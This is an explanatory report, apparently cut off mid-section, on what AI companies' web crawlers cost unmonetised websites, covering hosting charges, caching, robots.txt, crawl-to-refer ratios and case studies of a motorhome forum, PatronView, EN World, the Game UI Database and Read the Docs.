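# Who pays when AI crawlers visit: the costs to personal and non-commercial websites

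## What a crawler costs the website it visits

A web crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links from one page to the next. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build the indexes behind their results. AI companies and the firms that collect data for them now also run crawlers, which fetch pages in bulk to train models and answer users' questions. Each time a crawler fetches a page, a server that somebody pays for has to find or build the page and send it.

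Commercial sites earn money from advertising, subscriptions or sales. A hobbyist's forum, a free encyclopedia, an open-source program's manual and a museum's online catalogue usually have no such income. The owner, donors or a public institution pays for these unmonetised sites. Most public argument about AI crawling concerns news publishers, who lose readers and advertising to AI products and hope for licence fees. That argument doesn't fit unmonetised sites well, because they had no advertising to lose and often give their content away on purpose.

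It also combines the claim that AI companies should repay what a site spends on serving their crawlers with the separate claim that they should pay for the value of the content they take. A library with scans of out-of-copyright books may have high serving costs and nothing to license, while a poet with twenty pages of text has rights worth something and serving costs near zero. Serving costs are easier to determine, and they depend first on the route a page takes to its reader.

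### How a page reaches a visitor

When a browser opens a page, it sends a request to the site's own machine, the origin server. If the page is a finished file, the server reads it and sends it. Many forums, wikis and catalogues instead build each page when the request arrives. The server runs a program that queries a database, then sends the result as HTML, the format of web pages. Building a page takes processor time, and a search result or a comparison of two old versions of a document can take far more than a home page.

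Many owners reduce the load on their origin server by putting a content delivery network (CDN) in front of it. A CDN is a company's network of machines that keep copies of recently requested pages. *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, by Wildani and Ahmad, describes how this works at Cloudflare, a CDN company whose network carries more than a fifth of the web. A request usually goes to the nearest Cloudflare data centre, which looks for a valid copy of the page in its cache, the store of saved pages. If it finds one, it sends that copy and the origin server does nothing. If it doesn't, which is called a cache miss, the data centre fetches the page from the origin, passes it on, and keeps a copy until it expires or other pages push it out.

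Serving a page from the cache costs the site's owner little or nothing, but when a page isn't cached, the owner pays the full cost of building and sending it. Caches work well for human readers because they mostly visit a few popular pages. Crawlers tend to go through a whole site, including pages that people have long forgotten, so they request uncached pages more often.

A website owner can ask certain crawlers to stay away using robots.txt, a file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may fetch. The convention dates from 1994 and became a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The file doesn't block anything itself, so a crawler that ignores it can still fetch the page. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt* that the format can only allow or disallow access. An owner cannot use it to set a price or a rate, or to verify that a client calling itself GPTBot, the name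 of OpenAI's training crawler, is genuine. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public statistics service, Radar, found a rule against GPTBot in 639 of 4,367 robots.txt files from leading domains, or 14.6%.

### Training, search and agent crawlers

AI companies crawl for three main purposes, which differ in what a site may get in return. Training crawlers collect pages to train a model, whose answers can then draw on those pages without sending anyone to the source. Search crawlers build an index that an AI product uses to answer later questions, perhaps with links. Agent crawlers fetch a page when a user asks for something, such as flights for a holiday. Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025) uses the same division, but labels agent crawling "user action" and adds a group for crawlers with no declared purpose.

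The three also load a server differently. In July 2025 Cloudflare saw agent traffic rise and fall with the time of day, much as human traffic does, while training traffic was erratic and had no clear cycle. This irregularity matters to a website's owner because the server has to cope with its busiest hour.

Some crawlers serve several purposes. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, feeds both ordinary search and Google's AI products, so an owner who blocks it gives up a place in the search engine that supplies most visitors. According to SEOmator, training accounted for 43.8% of AI-bot requests in October 2026, mixed-purpose crawling for 39.2%, search for 11.6% and agents for 3.9%. The split between training and search is less certain than these figures imply, because it depends on how requests are labelled. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) compared two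 downloads of Cloudflare Radar's figures for August 2026 and found that Cloudflare had relabelled past data between them. Training's share of that month's requests rose from 40% to 48%, and search's fell by the same amount, although the crawling itself had not changed.

### How much web traffic is automated

Published figures for the share of web traffic that comes from bots, meaning automated clients of every kind, range from about a third to about two-thirds. They differ mostly because they are shares of different totals.

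In April 2026, Wildani and Ahmad put bots' share of traffic across Cloudflare's whole network at 32%, which nearly matches the 31.96% of all requests that TechnologyChecker took from Cloudflare Radar for that month. The share of all requests rose to a provisional 36.15% in September. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported 57.4% for the week to 5 June 2026, but that figure covers only requests for HTML pages. Radar uses this narrower base by default, which leaves out images, scripts, fonts and the calls that programs make to one another, according to Cloudflare's *Glossary*. SEOmator reports that bots' share of HTML requests had reached 65% by October 2026.

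Automation makes up a larger share of page requests than of all requests because people and crawlers load pages differently. A reader's browser fetches the HTML and then, often, dozens of images and scripts, each of which counts as a request. AI crawlers mostly fetch text. In October, HTML made up 72.9% of their requests and images 4.5%. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) attributes more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites to automation, which is true of page requests but not of all requests. The security company Imperva does report an automated majority of all requests, 51% for 2024 and above 53% for 2025, but Chowdhury notes that it counts traffic to its own customers, including calls between programs.

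Most bots are not AI crawlers, at least by Cloudflare's classification. In October 2026, AI bots made 6.3% of HTML requests, mixed-purpose crawlers like Googlebot made 4.0%, and other bots, such as uptime checkers and advertising networks, made 54.6%. According to Fortune (2026), detection systems catch only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature, so they can miss AI browsers that imitate a person. They also wrongly flagged 7 to 15% of real traffic as bots in a University of Bamberg study cited in The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*. On 24 September 2026, the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points in a day in each of the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, which may also have raised October's figures.

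About half of classified crawling in June 2026 was for training. The figure, 50.6%, is widely repeated, but PPC Land wrongly reported it as a share of all traffic. It also reported that search crawlers made up 10.7% of all traffic and bots in total 57.4%, but the training and search shares alone add up to 61.3%. The chart labels in Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview* show that crawl purpose is a share of automated crawl traffic. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, gives a similar training share of 52% for June.

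In October, AI bots and mixed-purpose crawlers together made 10.3% of HTML requests, and 43.8% of their crawling was for training, so crawling for training made up roughly 4.5% of page requests. That average would strain few servers, but the load on a particular site can be many times higher. Request counts are also a poor guide to what a site pays, because hosts do not charge by the request.

### What hosts charge for

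Hosting companies bill for traffic in four common ways. On a flat rate, the website owner pays a fixed monthly fee, and extra traffic doesn't raise it. The host bears the extra cost and may later pass it on through higher fees for all its customers. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately bears a cost, and with crawling that is often not the person billed.

Other hosts include a data allowance in the fee and charge an overage beyond it. DigitalOcean, which rents small virtual servers, charges $0.01 per GiB (a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte) of outbound data above the allowance, and nothing for inbound data. The crawler's request is thus free, and only the reply counts. DigitalOcean's *Billing Release Notes* list a plan introduced in 2022 at $4 a month, with one virtual processor and 500 GB of outbound data. The competing host Vultr also charges $0.01 per GB, and gives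 every account 2 TB a month free, according to Vultr's *How Are Bandwidth Caps Calculated?*

Large cloud companies charge by the gigabyte for egress, the data that leaves their servers. AWS gives each customer 100 GB a month free, according to *Amazon EC2*, its price page for rented servers. Beyond that, the rate starts at $0.09 per GB and falls to $0.05, according to CloudZero, a firm that helps companies track cloud spending. At the top rate, a gigabyte costs nine times what it costs at DigitalOcean or Vultr.

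The last arrangement is a free CDN tier, such as Cloudflare's free plan. The owner pays nothing for pages served from the cache. Requests for pages that aren't in the cache still reach the origin server, and the origin's host bills for them on its usual terms.

### A month's bill, worked through

A site's monthly cost of serving crawlers has four parts:

> cost = (data above the allowance × price per GB) + (cache misses × cost of building a page) + extra capacity and defences + (owner's hours × value of an hour)

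A host counts all traffic against the same allowance, so the amount crawlers add to the bill depends on how much of it human readers have already used. Page-building is a separate charge only where the host bills for computing time. On a fixed-fee server, it costs nothing extra until the machine is full and the site needs more capacity. Counting that expense under both page-building and capacity would overstate what crawlers cost the site.

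A site that receives 500,000 crawler fetches a month gets roughly one every five seconds. If the average reply is 100 KB, a page of text, the crawlers download 50 GB a month. If it is 2 MB, closer to a scanned document or a page with its images included, they download 1 TB. The table shows the cost in each case, assuming that crawlers are the only traffic, that every fetch reaches the origin server, and that the owner spends three hours a month on the problem, valued at $30 an hour.

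| Monthly cost | 100 KB per fetch (50 GB) | 2 MB per fetch (1 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Data, flat rate | $0 | $0 |
| Data, DigitalOcean's $4 plan | $0 | about $5 |
| Data, AWS at $0.09 per GB | $0 | $81 |
| Owner's three hours | $90 | $90 |

If readers have already used up the data allowances, the text site pays about 50 cents at DigitalOcean or $4.50 at AWS, and the site with heavy files pays about $10 or $90. The owner's time still costs more than the data, except for the site with heavy files at AWS, where the two are about equal. Three hours at $30 an hour cost as much as 1 TB of egress at nine cents per gigabyte, or 9 TB at one cent. An owner who treats those hours as a hobby will count only the data charge and may truthfully report that crawlers cost nothing, while one who pays a contractor will get a bill every month.

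A cache reduces the charge only for the requests it answers. If a free CDN tier answered 80% of the fetches in the 1 TB case, the origin would send 200 GB, and AWS would charge for 100 GB of it, or $9. If the crawlers asked only for pages that nobody had requested recently, the cache would hold none of them, and the charge would be $81 again.

Building pages for crawlers costs little on average, but bursts of requests can overload a small server. If each page takes a fifth of a second of processor time, half a million pages need about 28 hours of processing. Spread over a 720-hour month, that is worth 15 cents on the $4 server. But Wildani and Ahmad observe that AI bots often send large volumes of requests in parallel. If the same half-million requests arrived in a single day, the server would need 28 hours of processing in 24 and would fall behind even without any human readers. The owner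 would then have to rent a larger machine to handle a few bad days, set up defences, or let the site go down. The monthly average does not reflect these consequences, or the hours the owner spends reading logs, writing rules to block crawlers, and restarting a machine that has stopped responding.

Some of the work benefits nobody. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare says that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. Wildani and Ahmad add that a substantial fraction of popular AI crawlers' fetches end in an error or a redirect, often because the crawler mishandled the address.

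### What search engines gave in return

Search engines imposed the same kinds of cost for decades, but few owners objected, because the engines sent visitors to their sites. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025), by its chief executive, Matthew Prince, describes Google's offer to site owners: "let us copy your content for search, and we'll send you traffic." Owners could show these visitors advertising, sell them subscriptions, or just enjoy being read.

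When a site carries advertising, visitors from a search engine bring in income to set against the cost of the crawl. An unmonetised site gets no such income and has more pages to serve, though one that relies on donations may have found donors among the visitors. Search engines did bring its owner readers, who were the reason for putting up the site.

AI products reduce that return, since a user who has the answer has less reason to open the source. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi, 2026) found that wider access to AI search cut the use of ordinary search by 9.4%, with the largest losses of visits in informational categories. Many unmonetised sites publish this kind of material.

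### The crawl-to-refer ratio

The usual measure of the new exchange is the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor its products send. Cloudflare has published it since July 2025. Cloudflare counts the HTML page requests from all of a company's crawlers, which it recognises by the names they give, and divides that count by the number of HTML page requests whose Referer header contains the address of one of the company's websites. Browsers usually send this header when someone follows a link, which shows the receiving site where the visitor came from.

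For 19 to 26 June 2025 the ratios ran from 70,900:1 for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, down to 0.1:1 for the French company Mistral, which sent ten visitors for every page it crawled. SEOmator's monthly series shows how far they have moved since then:

| Pages crawled per visitor sent | January 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 548 | 484 |
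| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 340 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 2,372 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Mistral has moved from one end of the scale to the other. From August to October 2026, Cloudflare recorded crawling by Mistral but no referrals from it.

Sources differ on why Anthropic's ratio fell. SEOmator credits Claude's links to its sources, which began to send people to websites. Chowdhury connects the drop in the summer of 2026 with Anthropic's decision to split its crawling among several separately named agents. The share of all crawler traffic from ClaudeBot, Anthropic's main crawler, also fell, from 19.5% in July to 11.8% in October. The numbers of crawler requests and referred visitors were probably both changing, so a lower ratio alone does not mean that a website is receiving fewer requests.

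The measure misses some of the visits an AI company sends to websites, because links opened from an app often carry no Referer header. At the launch, Cloudflare acknowledged that Claude's app sent no header, that the same was probably true of other apps, and that the size of the error was unknown. The error also varies by product. SearchPilot, a firm that tests how changes to websites affect their search traffic, estimates that about 70% of visits from Perplexity carry referrer information, against about 9% from Google's Gemini, and attributes much of the difference to mobile use. Even within ChatGPT, some links pass this information and others do not, according to tests reported in Ahrefs' *AI Assistants Are Breaking Web Analytics and Hurting Their Future*.

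Most of the October 2026 rise in the table was caused by this measurement distortion. ChatGPT adds a tag to the links it displays, so SEOmator could recognise ChatGPT visits to its own website even when the header was missing. The header was present in 149 of 274 visits in the week of 13 September, but in only 3 of 601 in the week of 18 October. Although visits to the site had more than doubled, OpenAI's weekly ratio on Radar climbed from 361:1 to 1,995:1 over the month.

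Correcting this flaw would not eliminate the gap with search. If only 9% of Claude's visits carried the header, as with Gemini, Anthropic's true October ratio would be about 44:1, still more than ten times Google's. For Perplexity, 70% of whose visits are counted, the correction lowers the ratio from 4,049:1 to about 2,800:1.

For an unmonetised site, a more basic limit is that the ratio measures neither the amount of data transferred nor its cost. A ratio of 484:1 could describe 484 fetches or 484 million. It covers only HTML pages, so it leaves out the scans, archives and software packages that make up the expensive 1 TB case. It is also an average over very different sites. In August 2025 Cloudflare put Anthropic's ratio at nearly 50,000:1 overall and 2,500:1 for news sites. Cloudflare groups sites by industry and has no category for those that earn nothing. Individual sites can differ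 even more from the average. On Cloudflare's network in October 2026, Claude appeared to send more than twice as many visitors as ChatGPT, while on SEOmator's own site ChatGPT sent about 87 times as many as Claude.

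## Sites run by one person: a motorhome forum and a donor database

### A bill for old photographs

On 1 January 2026, the hosting company for a small web forum billed the forum's owner $155 for going over the data allowance. The forum is for people who own one model of motorhome, which went out of production 25 years ago, and it gets one new post in a busy week. It has no advertising or donation link, and the owner pays for it personally. The hosting account also holds a few other sites and had never gone over its allowance before. It costs about $400 a year, so the overage charge came to 39% of a year's hosting.

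The owner's public post about the bill gives the day but not the year. Early replies recommended Anubis and go-away, two programs that screen out bots. Both first came out in 2025, so the crawling happened in December 2025.

Data use on the account jumped on 17 December. The host's support staff traced the jump to the forum and found AI crawlers going through it repeatedly. The owner names only OpenAI's, which was hitting the site especially hard. Over the years members had attached about 1,500 files, mostly photographs, to their posts, and these take up about 1.5 GB of disk space. The crawler downloaded 1.5 TB of them, equivalent to fetching every file a thousand times.

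The average attachment is about 1 MB, so the crawler made roughly 1.5 million downloads. If it made them between 17 and 31 December, it averaged about 100,000 a day, or slightly more than one a second. Few servers would slow down noticeably at that rate, which may be why the owner learned of the problem from a bill.

The bill depended on the hosting contract as much as on the crawler. If the whole charge was for the attachments, the host charged about ten cents per gigabyte, close to the top rate at AWS. DigitalOcean or Vultr would have charged about $15 at most for the same traffic. One reply to the post mentioned rented servers at around €80 a year with 20 TB of data a month, on which the same crawling would have cost nothing extra. The owner, who prefers a fixed price to a bill that varies with use, planned to look for another host before the contract ended in July.

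The owner first restricted the pictures to logged-in members, but the requests kept coming. A robots.txt rule against GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, did not stop them either, and the owner suspected that the crawler rarely reread the file. In its documentation, OpenAI tells site owners to use robots.txt to block GPTBot. It says a change can take about 24 hours to affect search results, but gives no such period for training. The owner finally took the forum offline and, on the host's advice, put it behind Cloudflare's free plan.

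The owner also complained to OpenAI. A chatbot recommended using robots.txt, and then someone who seemed to be a human employee emailed the same advice. The owner asked for a billing address to charge OpenAI for the $155 and the time spent on the problem, but had little hope of being paid. Meanwhile, the host offered to waive the fee as a courtesy if the owner dealt with the cause. The host therefore covered the data charge, the owner spent time on the problem, and members couldn't use the forum for some days.

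The owner claimed only serving costs, not payment for the photographs, and called the repeated downloads a bug that OpenAI was responsible for. The owner cited Netgear as a precedent. The equipment maker's routers had flooded a University of Wisconsin server with requests for the time of day, and Netgear compensated the university for the traffic.

A few large files can cause this kind of trouble on almost any site. Another hobbyist had posted some desktop wallpapers, and bots downloaded them repeatedly, using 100 GB in twelve days. The host then suspended the account because it had reached a data limit that the owner had set long before and forgotten. The suspension took the site down but prevented a large bill.

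### What visitor statistics leave out

PatronView, a database of donors to American museums and other cultural institutions, has 1.5 million pages, compared with the 1,500 attachments on the motorhome forum. Nick Gray, who runs it from Austin, Texas, compiled the pages from non-profit organisations' tax returns, annual reports and the donor lists on museum walls. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots*, published on 7 August 2026, is his account of a year spent fighting bots.

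In the week Gray published it, the server answered 2.5 million requests and sent 1.28 million full pages. His visitor statistics for the same week showed 5,977 page views, about one for every 214 pages sent.

The two counts differ because they come from different places. Gray uses Plausible, a statistics program that works, like Google Analytics, through a short piece of JavaScript in each page. When a browser opens the page, it runs the script, which sends a message to the statistics program, and the program adds one to its count. Most crawlers take the HTML and never run the scripts in it, so the program receives no message and counts nothing. A server log doesn't depend on the visitor's browser. The server writes a line for every request it answers, normally with the time, the address the request came from, the page, and the name the client gave for itself. (If a CDN answers some requests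 from its cache, those appear only in the CDN's records.)

Subtracting one count from the other gives only a rough number of bots. Some people block statistics scripts, so Plausible misses part of the human audience. But even if it missed half of all human page views, people would have received less than 1% of the pages. Plausible also counts some bots as people, because some bots run JavaScript. In November 2025, about 4,000 apparent visitors appeared in Gray's statistics over a few days. Each looked at a single page, almost always a type of page that only a tenth of real visitors open, and none had followed a link from another site.

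Bots make up a far larger share of PatronView's traffic than the average, which SEOmator put at 65% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in October. The main reason is probably that the site has so many pages and only about 500 visitors a day. At 1.28 million pages a week, the bots together fetch enough to cover the whole site about once every eight days. At that rate, a personal site of twenty pages would get fewer than three fetches a day. The bot on the motorhome forum seems to have been malfunctioning, but PatronView's need not be. Crawlers that are only updating their copies will produce figures like Gray's on a large site with a small audience.

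### 35,000 pages for one visitor

In one week, Anthropic's search crawler, Claude-SearchBot, requested 420,680 pages from Gray's site, while Claude sent it 12 visitors, according to PPC Land's *PatronView blocks Amazon's AI crawler after 117,000 daily page reads*. In June 2026, Gray calculated the crawler's crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages crawled for each visitor sent, as 35,000 to 1. He quotes a Cloudflare figure of about 3,000 to 1 for Anthropic in general. On his site, the ratio was 46 to 1 for Googlebot and 406 to 1 for Microsoft's Bingbot.

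The calculation used only 12 visitors, so another dozen would have halved the ratio. Fewer than 12 people may have come to the site. According to PPC Land, Gray counted the visitors from the activity of Claude-User, the agent that fetches a page when someone using Claude asks for it. The 12 visits used 175 KB in total, about 15 KB each, which is as consistent with a program reading the text as with a person opening the page.

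The data cost almost nothing despite this ratio. Claude-SearchBot downloaded 4.63 GB that week, or about 11 KB per page. This would cost 42 cents at the top AWS rate, and it would fit easily within AWS's free monthly allowance. OpenAI's crawler downloaded over 300 times as much data from the motorhome forum, where the files were photographs.

Gray blocked Claude-SearchBot anyway, because it sent him no visitors. Its requests fell from roughly 60,000 a day to about 25. Gray used a firewall, which refuses requests, so the drop shows only that the crawler mostly stops making requests when they are refused. It doesn't show that Anthropic's crawlers respect robots.txt, as the company states, though PPC Land treats it as support for that claim. Amazon's search crawler was slower to stop. It had been reading 117,000 pages a day to supply answers in Amazon's shopping assistant and in Alexa, and had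 never sent a visitor. About two days after Gray blocked it, it still made 43,150 attempts in 24 hours.

### A year of blocking

Before AI crawlers became a problem for Gray, companies that sell search-ranking data, such as Semrush and Ahrefs, crawled the site repeatedly. He blocked their bots in robots.txt and then with firewall rules at Cloudflare.

On 22 April 2026, the site received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 IP addresses, nearly all of them in China. That averages 42 requests a second, but each address averaged only about ten requests that day, so limiting how many requests one address can make, a common defence, would have stopped very few of them. In the first ten hours, Cloudflare responded to 1.18 million of the requests with a challenge, an automatic test meant to tell browsers from bots. Gray noticed that an alarming number of the bots passed.

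The next day he blocked all of China. When similar waves came from Vietnam and Singapore, he blocked those countries too. He probably lost few readers, since 95.9% of his search traffic comes from the United States and 1.3% from Canada. Other owners lose more readers this way. In *webspace invaders*, Ott (2026) describes how the host of his personal site responded to a flood of bots by blocking Canada and much of the rest of the world, which shut out a reader in Montreal.

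Country blocks also fail when the traffic comes from the readers' own country. In late July, the number of addresses contacting PatronView each day rose from about 18,000 to 124,000, and the new ones belonged to American household connections. Gray added more rules, including one that blocked browsers years out of date. By August he had nine, all of which he publishes in the post.

Some of the defences against scrapers made the site worse for readers. Gray found that a Cloudflare bot-detection script was taking 2,875 milliseconds to load on a mid-range phone, ten times as long as all of PatronView's own scripts. He turned it off on 5 August. Five hours later, a scraper running on Microsoft's cloud took 23,000 pages in an hour, using more than 80 addresses so that each stayed under his limit.

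It is hard to know how many people such rules turn away. Over 48 hours, Cloudflare issued 106,437 challenges to PatronView's visitors, who solved 252 of them, or 0.24%. Gray takes this as confirmation that nearly all the challenged visitors were bots. He is probably right, given the volume, but the low rate doesn't prove it, because a person who sees the challenge and leaves also counts as a failure.

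PatronView normally costs about $90 a month to run. During one period of heavy scraping the bill rose by roughly 500%, which would make it about $540. Most bot requests get a cached copy that costs Gray very little, but he believes the same traffic would threaten the site's survival on an ordinary rented server. Computing is the more likely problem there. If every request on 22 April had been for a page that took a fifth of a second to build, the server would have needed more than eight processors working all day. The data charge alone would not threaten the site, since 1.28 million pages a week at 11 KB each is about 60 GB a month.

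Gray doesn't say how many hours he spent. At $30 an hour, three hours a month would equal the site's normal running costs, and he very likely spent more than that over a year of reading logs and rewriting rules. When he wrote about the April flood on social media, site owner Chris Lewicki replied that he had given up fighting the crawlers because his countermeasures were making his life too complicated.

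Gray admits that he collects his own data by scraping public documents. "I'm a scraper writing a blog post complaining about scrapers," he writes. He also built the site with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and uses it to refine the rules that block Anthropic's crawler. He defends his scraping by saying that he visits his sources a few times a year, while bots visit his site thousands of times a day. That distinction is reasonable if his complaint is about load. It is weaker support for a claim to be paid for the content, because other people first published the facts, although he did the work of collecting them.

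Gray says he would gladly sell Amazon the 3.5 million pages a month its crawler was reading, at a fair rate, if he had access to a market for them. If those pages are as small as the ones Anthropic's crawler took, sending them would cost about $3.50 a month at the top AWS rate. A payment that covered only the data transfer would hardly be worth invoicing. Any fee large enough to interest Gray would also have to cover his time and defences, or pay for the database itself.

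### EN World and the Game UI Database

EN World, a long-running news site and forum for tabletop role-playing games, had a similar problem. In September 2026 its owner, Russ Morrissey, told readers that waves of up to 90,000 AI bots were slowing the site badly and that he was struggling to keep up with blocking them. Girdwood (2026), in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots*, explains that a forum's database can hold only so many connections open at once, so when bots occupy them all, human readers have to wait.

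The problem got worse in October, when nearly 200,000 bots were on the site at one time, according to Codega (2026) in *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms*. EN World shut down on 5 October and was back by the next morning. On the morning of 8 October only logged-in readers could use it, but it reopened to everyone later that day.

These counts probably refer to addresses or sessions, not separate programs. Forum software commonly counts the addresses that have recently requested a page to show how many guests are online, so one scraper using many addresses can look like many guests. PatronView's flood in April came from more than 360,000 addresses. EN World also has income from Patreon donations and an attached publishing business. That income may help pay for a larger server, but readers still can't use the forum when it is closed.

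Edd Coates, a game designer, runs the Game UI Database at a loss. He spent five years collecting its more than 55,000 screenshots of video game menus, maps and health bars, which other designers can use as a free reference. In the late summer of 2024, pages began to load slowly, and then the site stopped working. *This was essentially a two-week long DDoS attack* (Kerr, 2024) reports that Jay Peet, who hosts the site on a private server, saw 10 active users in the visitor statistics but between 200 and 300 active requests on the server. (A DDoS attack is a flood of requests meant to knock a site offline.) The traffic came from a single IP address belonging to OpenAI. The site recovered immediately after Peet blocked the company's addresses.

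Coates paid nothing for the data, because the server has no bandwidth charge. He and Peet estimated what it would have cost at AWS, which Kerr gives as £850 a day and Business Insider's *Like digital locusts, OpenAI and Anthropic AI bots cause havoc* (2024) gives as $850. Peet had measured 60 to 70 GB in ten minutes, which would be about 9 to 10 TB a day if it continued. At nine cents per gigabyte, that would cost between $780 and $910, so the dollar figure is correct. The estimate still extrapolates a full day's cost from ten minutes of traffic.

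Coates said that the crawler had got stuck in a loop and was reloading the home page 200 times a second, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that it was making about two requests a second. OpenAI's figure is hard to reconcile with Peet's measurement, because each reply would have had to be 50 MB or more, which is implausible for a web page. At the rate Coates gave, each reply would have been about half a megabyte, a normal size for a page with pictures. OpenAI may have been quoting an average over a longer period that included hours when the crawler was inactive.

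Two years later, blocking one company's addresses no longer solves the problem. In October 2026, Kerr reported in *There will definitely have to be some sort of restriction* that more sophisticated bots were again causing serious downtime, and that Coates was considering limits on who could use the database. Such limits would affect the designers he built it for.

### What an owner's account can prove

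These owners saw their own bills and logs, and many of their figures can be checked against one another, as Peet's can. Their accounts are good evidence that the crawling happened and cost them something, but they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people whose sites run normally have little reason to write about them.

Some site owners report milder problems, mostly in replies on technical forums. In the discussion *Are other instance admins running into AI crawlers impacting availability?*, one participant had noticed no unusual crawling. Another found that crawlers listed in their robots.txt file disappeared from the logs, though this could take a few days. A forum owner in *Crazy amount of guests* says unwanted bots, not counting Google's and Bing's crawlers, make up about 40% of traffic on average and more than 70% on bad days, which is a nuisance but well below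 PatronView's 99%.

Heavy traffic doesn't always cause hardship. Tumbleson (2026), an engineer in Florida, discovered that a site running on one $40-a-month server was receiving nearly 2 million requests a day. The server coped, and Tumbleson was mostly impressed that it could. PatronView's server answered far fewer requests in an average week, about 360,000 a day. Whether traffic causes an owner hardship depends a good deal on how the site is built and how the host charges.

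The other weakness is that the senders of the requests are hard to identify. Tumbleson's logs contained 4.6 million requests from GPTBot, 3.1 million from Apple's crawler and more than 2 million each from Meta's and Amazon's. The largest group, at 14 million, had the label "Human". Tumbleson had sorted the requests with the help of an AI tool, and a scraper that presents itself as an ordinary browser could easily end up in that group.

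Any program can call itself GPTBot, so the name in a log doesn't prove who sent a request. David Senecal of Akamai, another CDN company, told Business Insider that his firm tracks impostors posing as OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers. An owner can check a request by comparing its address with the list that OpenAI publishes, which held 21 blocks of addresses in August 2026, according to PPC Land. Peet traced the Game UI Database's traffic to an address that belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI confirmed that its crawler had visited the site. The motorhome forum's owner relied on what the host's support staff had found and doesn't mention anyone checking the addresses.

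There is nothing to compare when the traffic is unnamed. In December 2025, around the time the motorhome forum was in trouble, traffic from many unrelated networks took down another forum, which was on shared hosting. Its owner, postcd, got most of the traffic under control with a free Cloudflare account, then asked other site owners what it had been (*How to deal with a sudden intensive bot traffic*, 2025). "AI bots" is Morrissey's own description of the traffic at EN World, and neither Girdwood nor Codega names a company behind it. Gray knows that his largest flood of traffic came mostly from China, but not who sent it or what they wanted the pages for. The sender could have been a company training a model, a data broker, or someone copying the database to republish it.

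This uncertainty matters most to an owner who wants to be repaid. The motorhome forum's owner could at least demand $155 from OpenAI, while Gray had nobody to bill despite having counted 361,844 addresses.

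## Read the Docs: paying to send the same files again

Read the Docs, a free service that hosts manuals for open-source software projects, had the same problem as the motorhome forum on a much larger scale, but the company behind the crawler repaid the bandwidth charge. Read the Docs co-founder Eric Holscher described the case in the service's *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (July 2024).

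### 73 terabytes of zipped manuals

In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 TB of zipped manuals from Read the Docs, almost 10 TB of it in a single day. The bandwidth cost the service over $5,000. Holscher doesn't name the company, but he says a bug made its crawler download the same files over and over. The crawler also didn't limit its bandwidth use or check whether files had changed. Read the Docs limits requests from each IP address, but this didn't help because the traffic came from many addresses.

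Read the Docs' own setup increased the bill. Downloads from its CDN cache cost nothing, but the crawler was using an old web address for the files, and an old redirect sent it to a part of the site that Read the Docs keeps out of the cache for security reasons. The origin server therefore had to send the file for each download. Holscher planned to point the redirect at the cached copies.

That change would help against a crawler that keeps requesting the same file, but less against one that requests many different files. PPC Land reports that in research by Cloudflare and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, published in April 2026, more than 90% of the pages that large-scale crawlers process had unique content. Even at Read the Docs, people download many zipped manuals so rarely that the cached copy has usually expired by the next request.

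Read the Docs blocked the crawler, then temporarily blocked every bot that Cloudflare classed as an AI crawler. Downloads fell by 75%, from about 800 GB a day to 200 GB. Holscher estimated that the blocked traffic would have cost about $50 a day, or $1,500 a month, if all of it had reached the origin server. The actual saving was probably smaller, since the cache would have served some of those requests.

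The company responded quickly to the bug report and paid for the bandwidth. Holscher doesn't mention any payment for staff time, although he says dealing with abusive crawlers took a lot of it. In June, a second bot downloaded another 10 TB, which would have cost about $685 at May's price. It identified itself as Facebook's content downloader, but Holscher couldn't tell whether Facebook's parent company, Meta, or someone else was using the tool to crawl the site. His email to the contact address in the bot's name bounced, and Facebook never replied to his messages.

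### The same traffic on other contracts

Read the Docs paid $5,000 for 73 TB, or just under seven cents per gigabyte, which is within AWS's price range. DigitalOcean or Vultr, at a cent per gigabyte, would have charged around $700. A flat-rate host would have charged nothing extra. A reader recommended €80-a-year servers, each with 20 TB of data a month, to the motorhome forum's owner. Four of them would have had enough allowance for the 73 TB, at about €27 a month.

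The traffic would still have caused problems under a cheaper contract. Sending 10 TB in a day takes an average of more than 900 megabits per second, which nearly fills the one-gigabit connection common on rented servers. On one such server, Read the Docs would have paid no overage charges, but people trying to open a manual would have had to wait.

Read the Docs also had a reason to use an expensive host. AWS and Cloudflare sponsor its free service with limited credit each year, and Holscher expected the crawlers to use up the AWS credit early. AWS pays for the traffic until the credit runs out, and then Read the Docs pays AWS's prices for all its visitors, including people.

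### Asking whether a file has changed

The check missing from the crawler is a standard part of the web called a conditional request. It relies on headers, the lines of information that accompany every request and reply. One of the files in Holscher's post, a zipped manual for an old version of the machine-learning library Chainer, shows how it works:

1. The crawler requests the file for the first time. The server sends all 5.9 MB, with a header giving the date of the last change, 11 February 2021, and another giving an ETag, a short code that serves as the file's fingerprint.
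2. The crawler stores the file together with the date and the ETag.
3. On its next visit, the crawler includes the stored date or ETag in its request.
4. The server compares it with the current file. If they match, the server replies "304 Not Modified" and sends no file. If they don't, it sends the new version with a new date and ETag.

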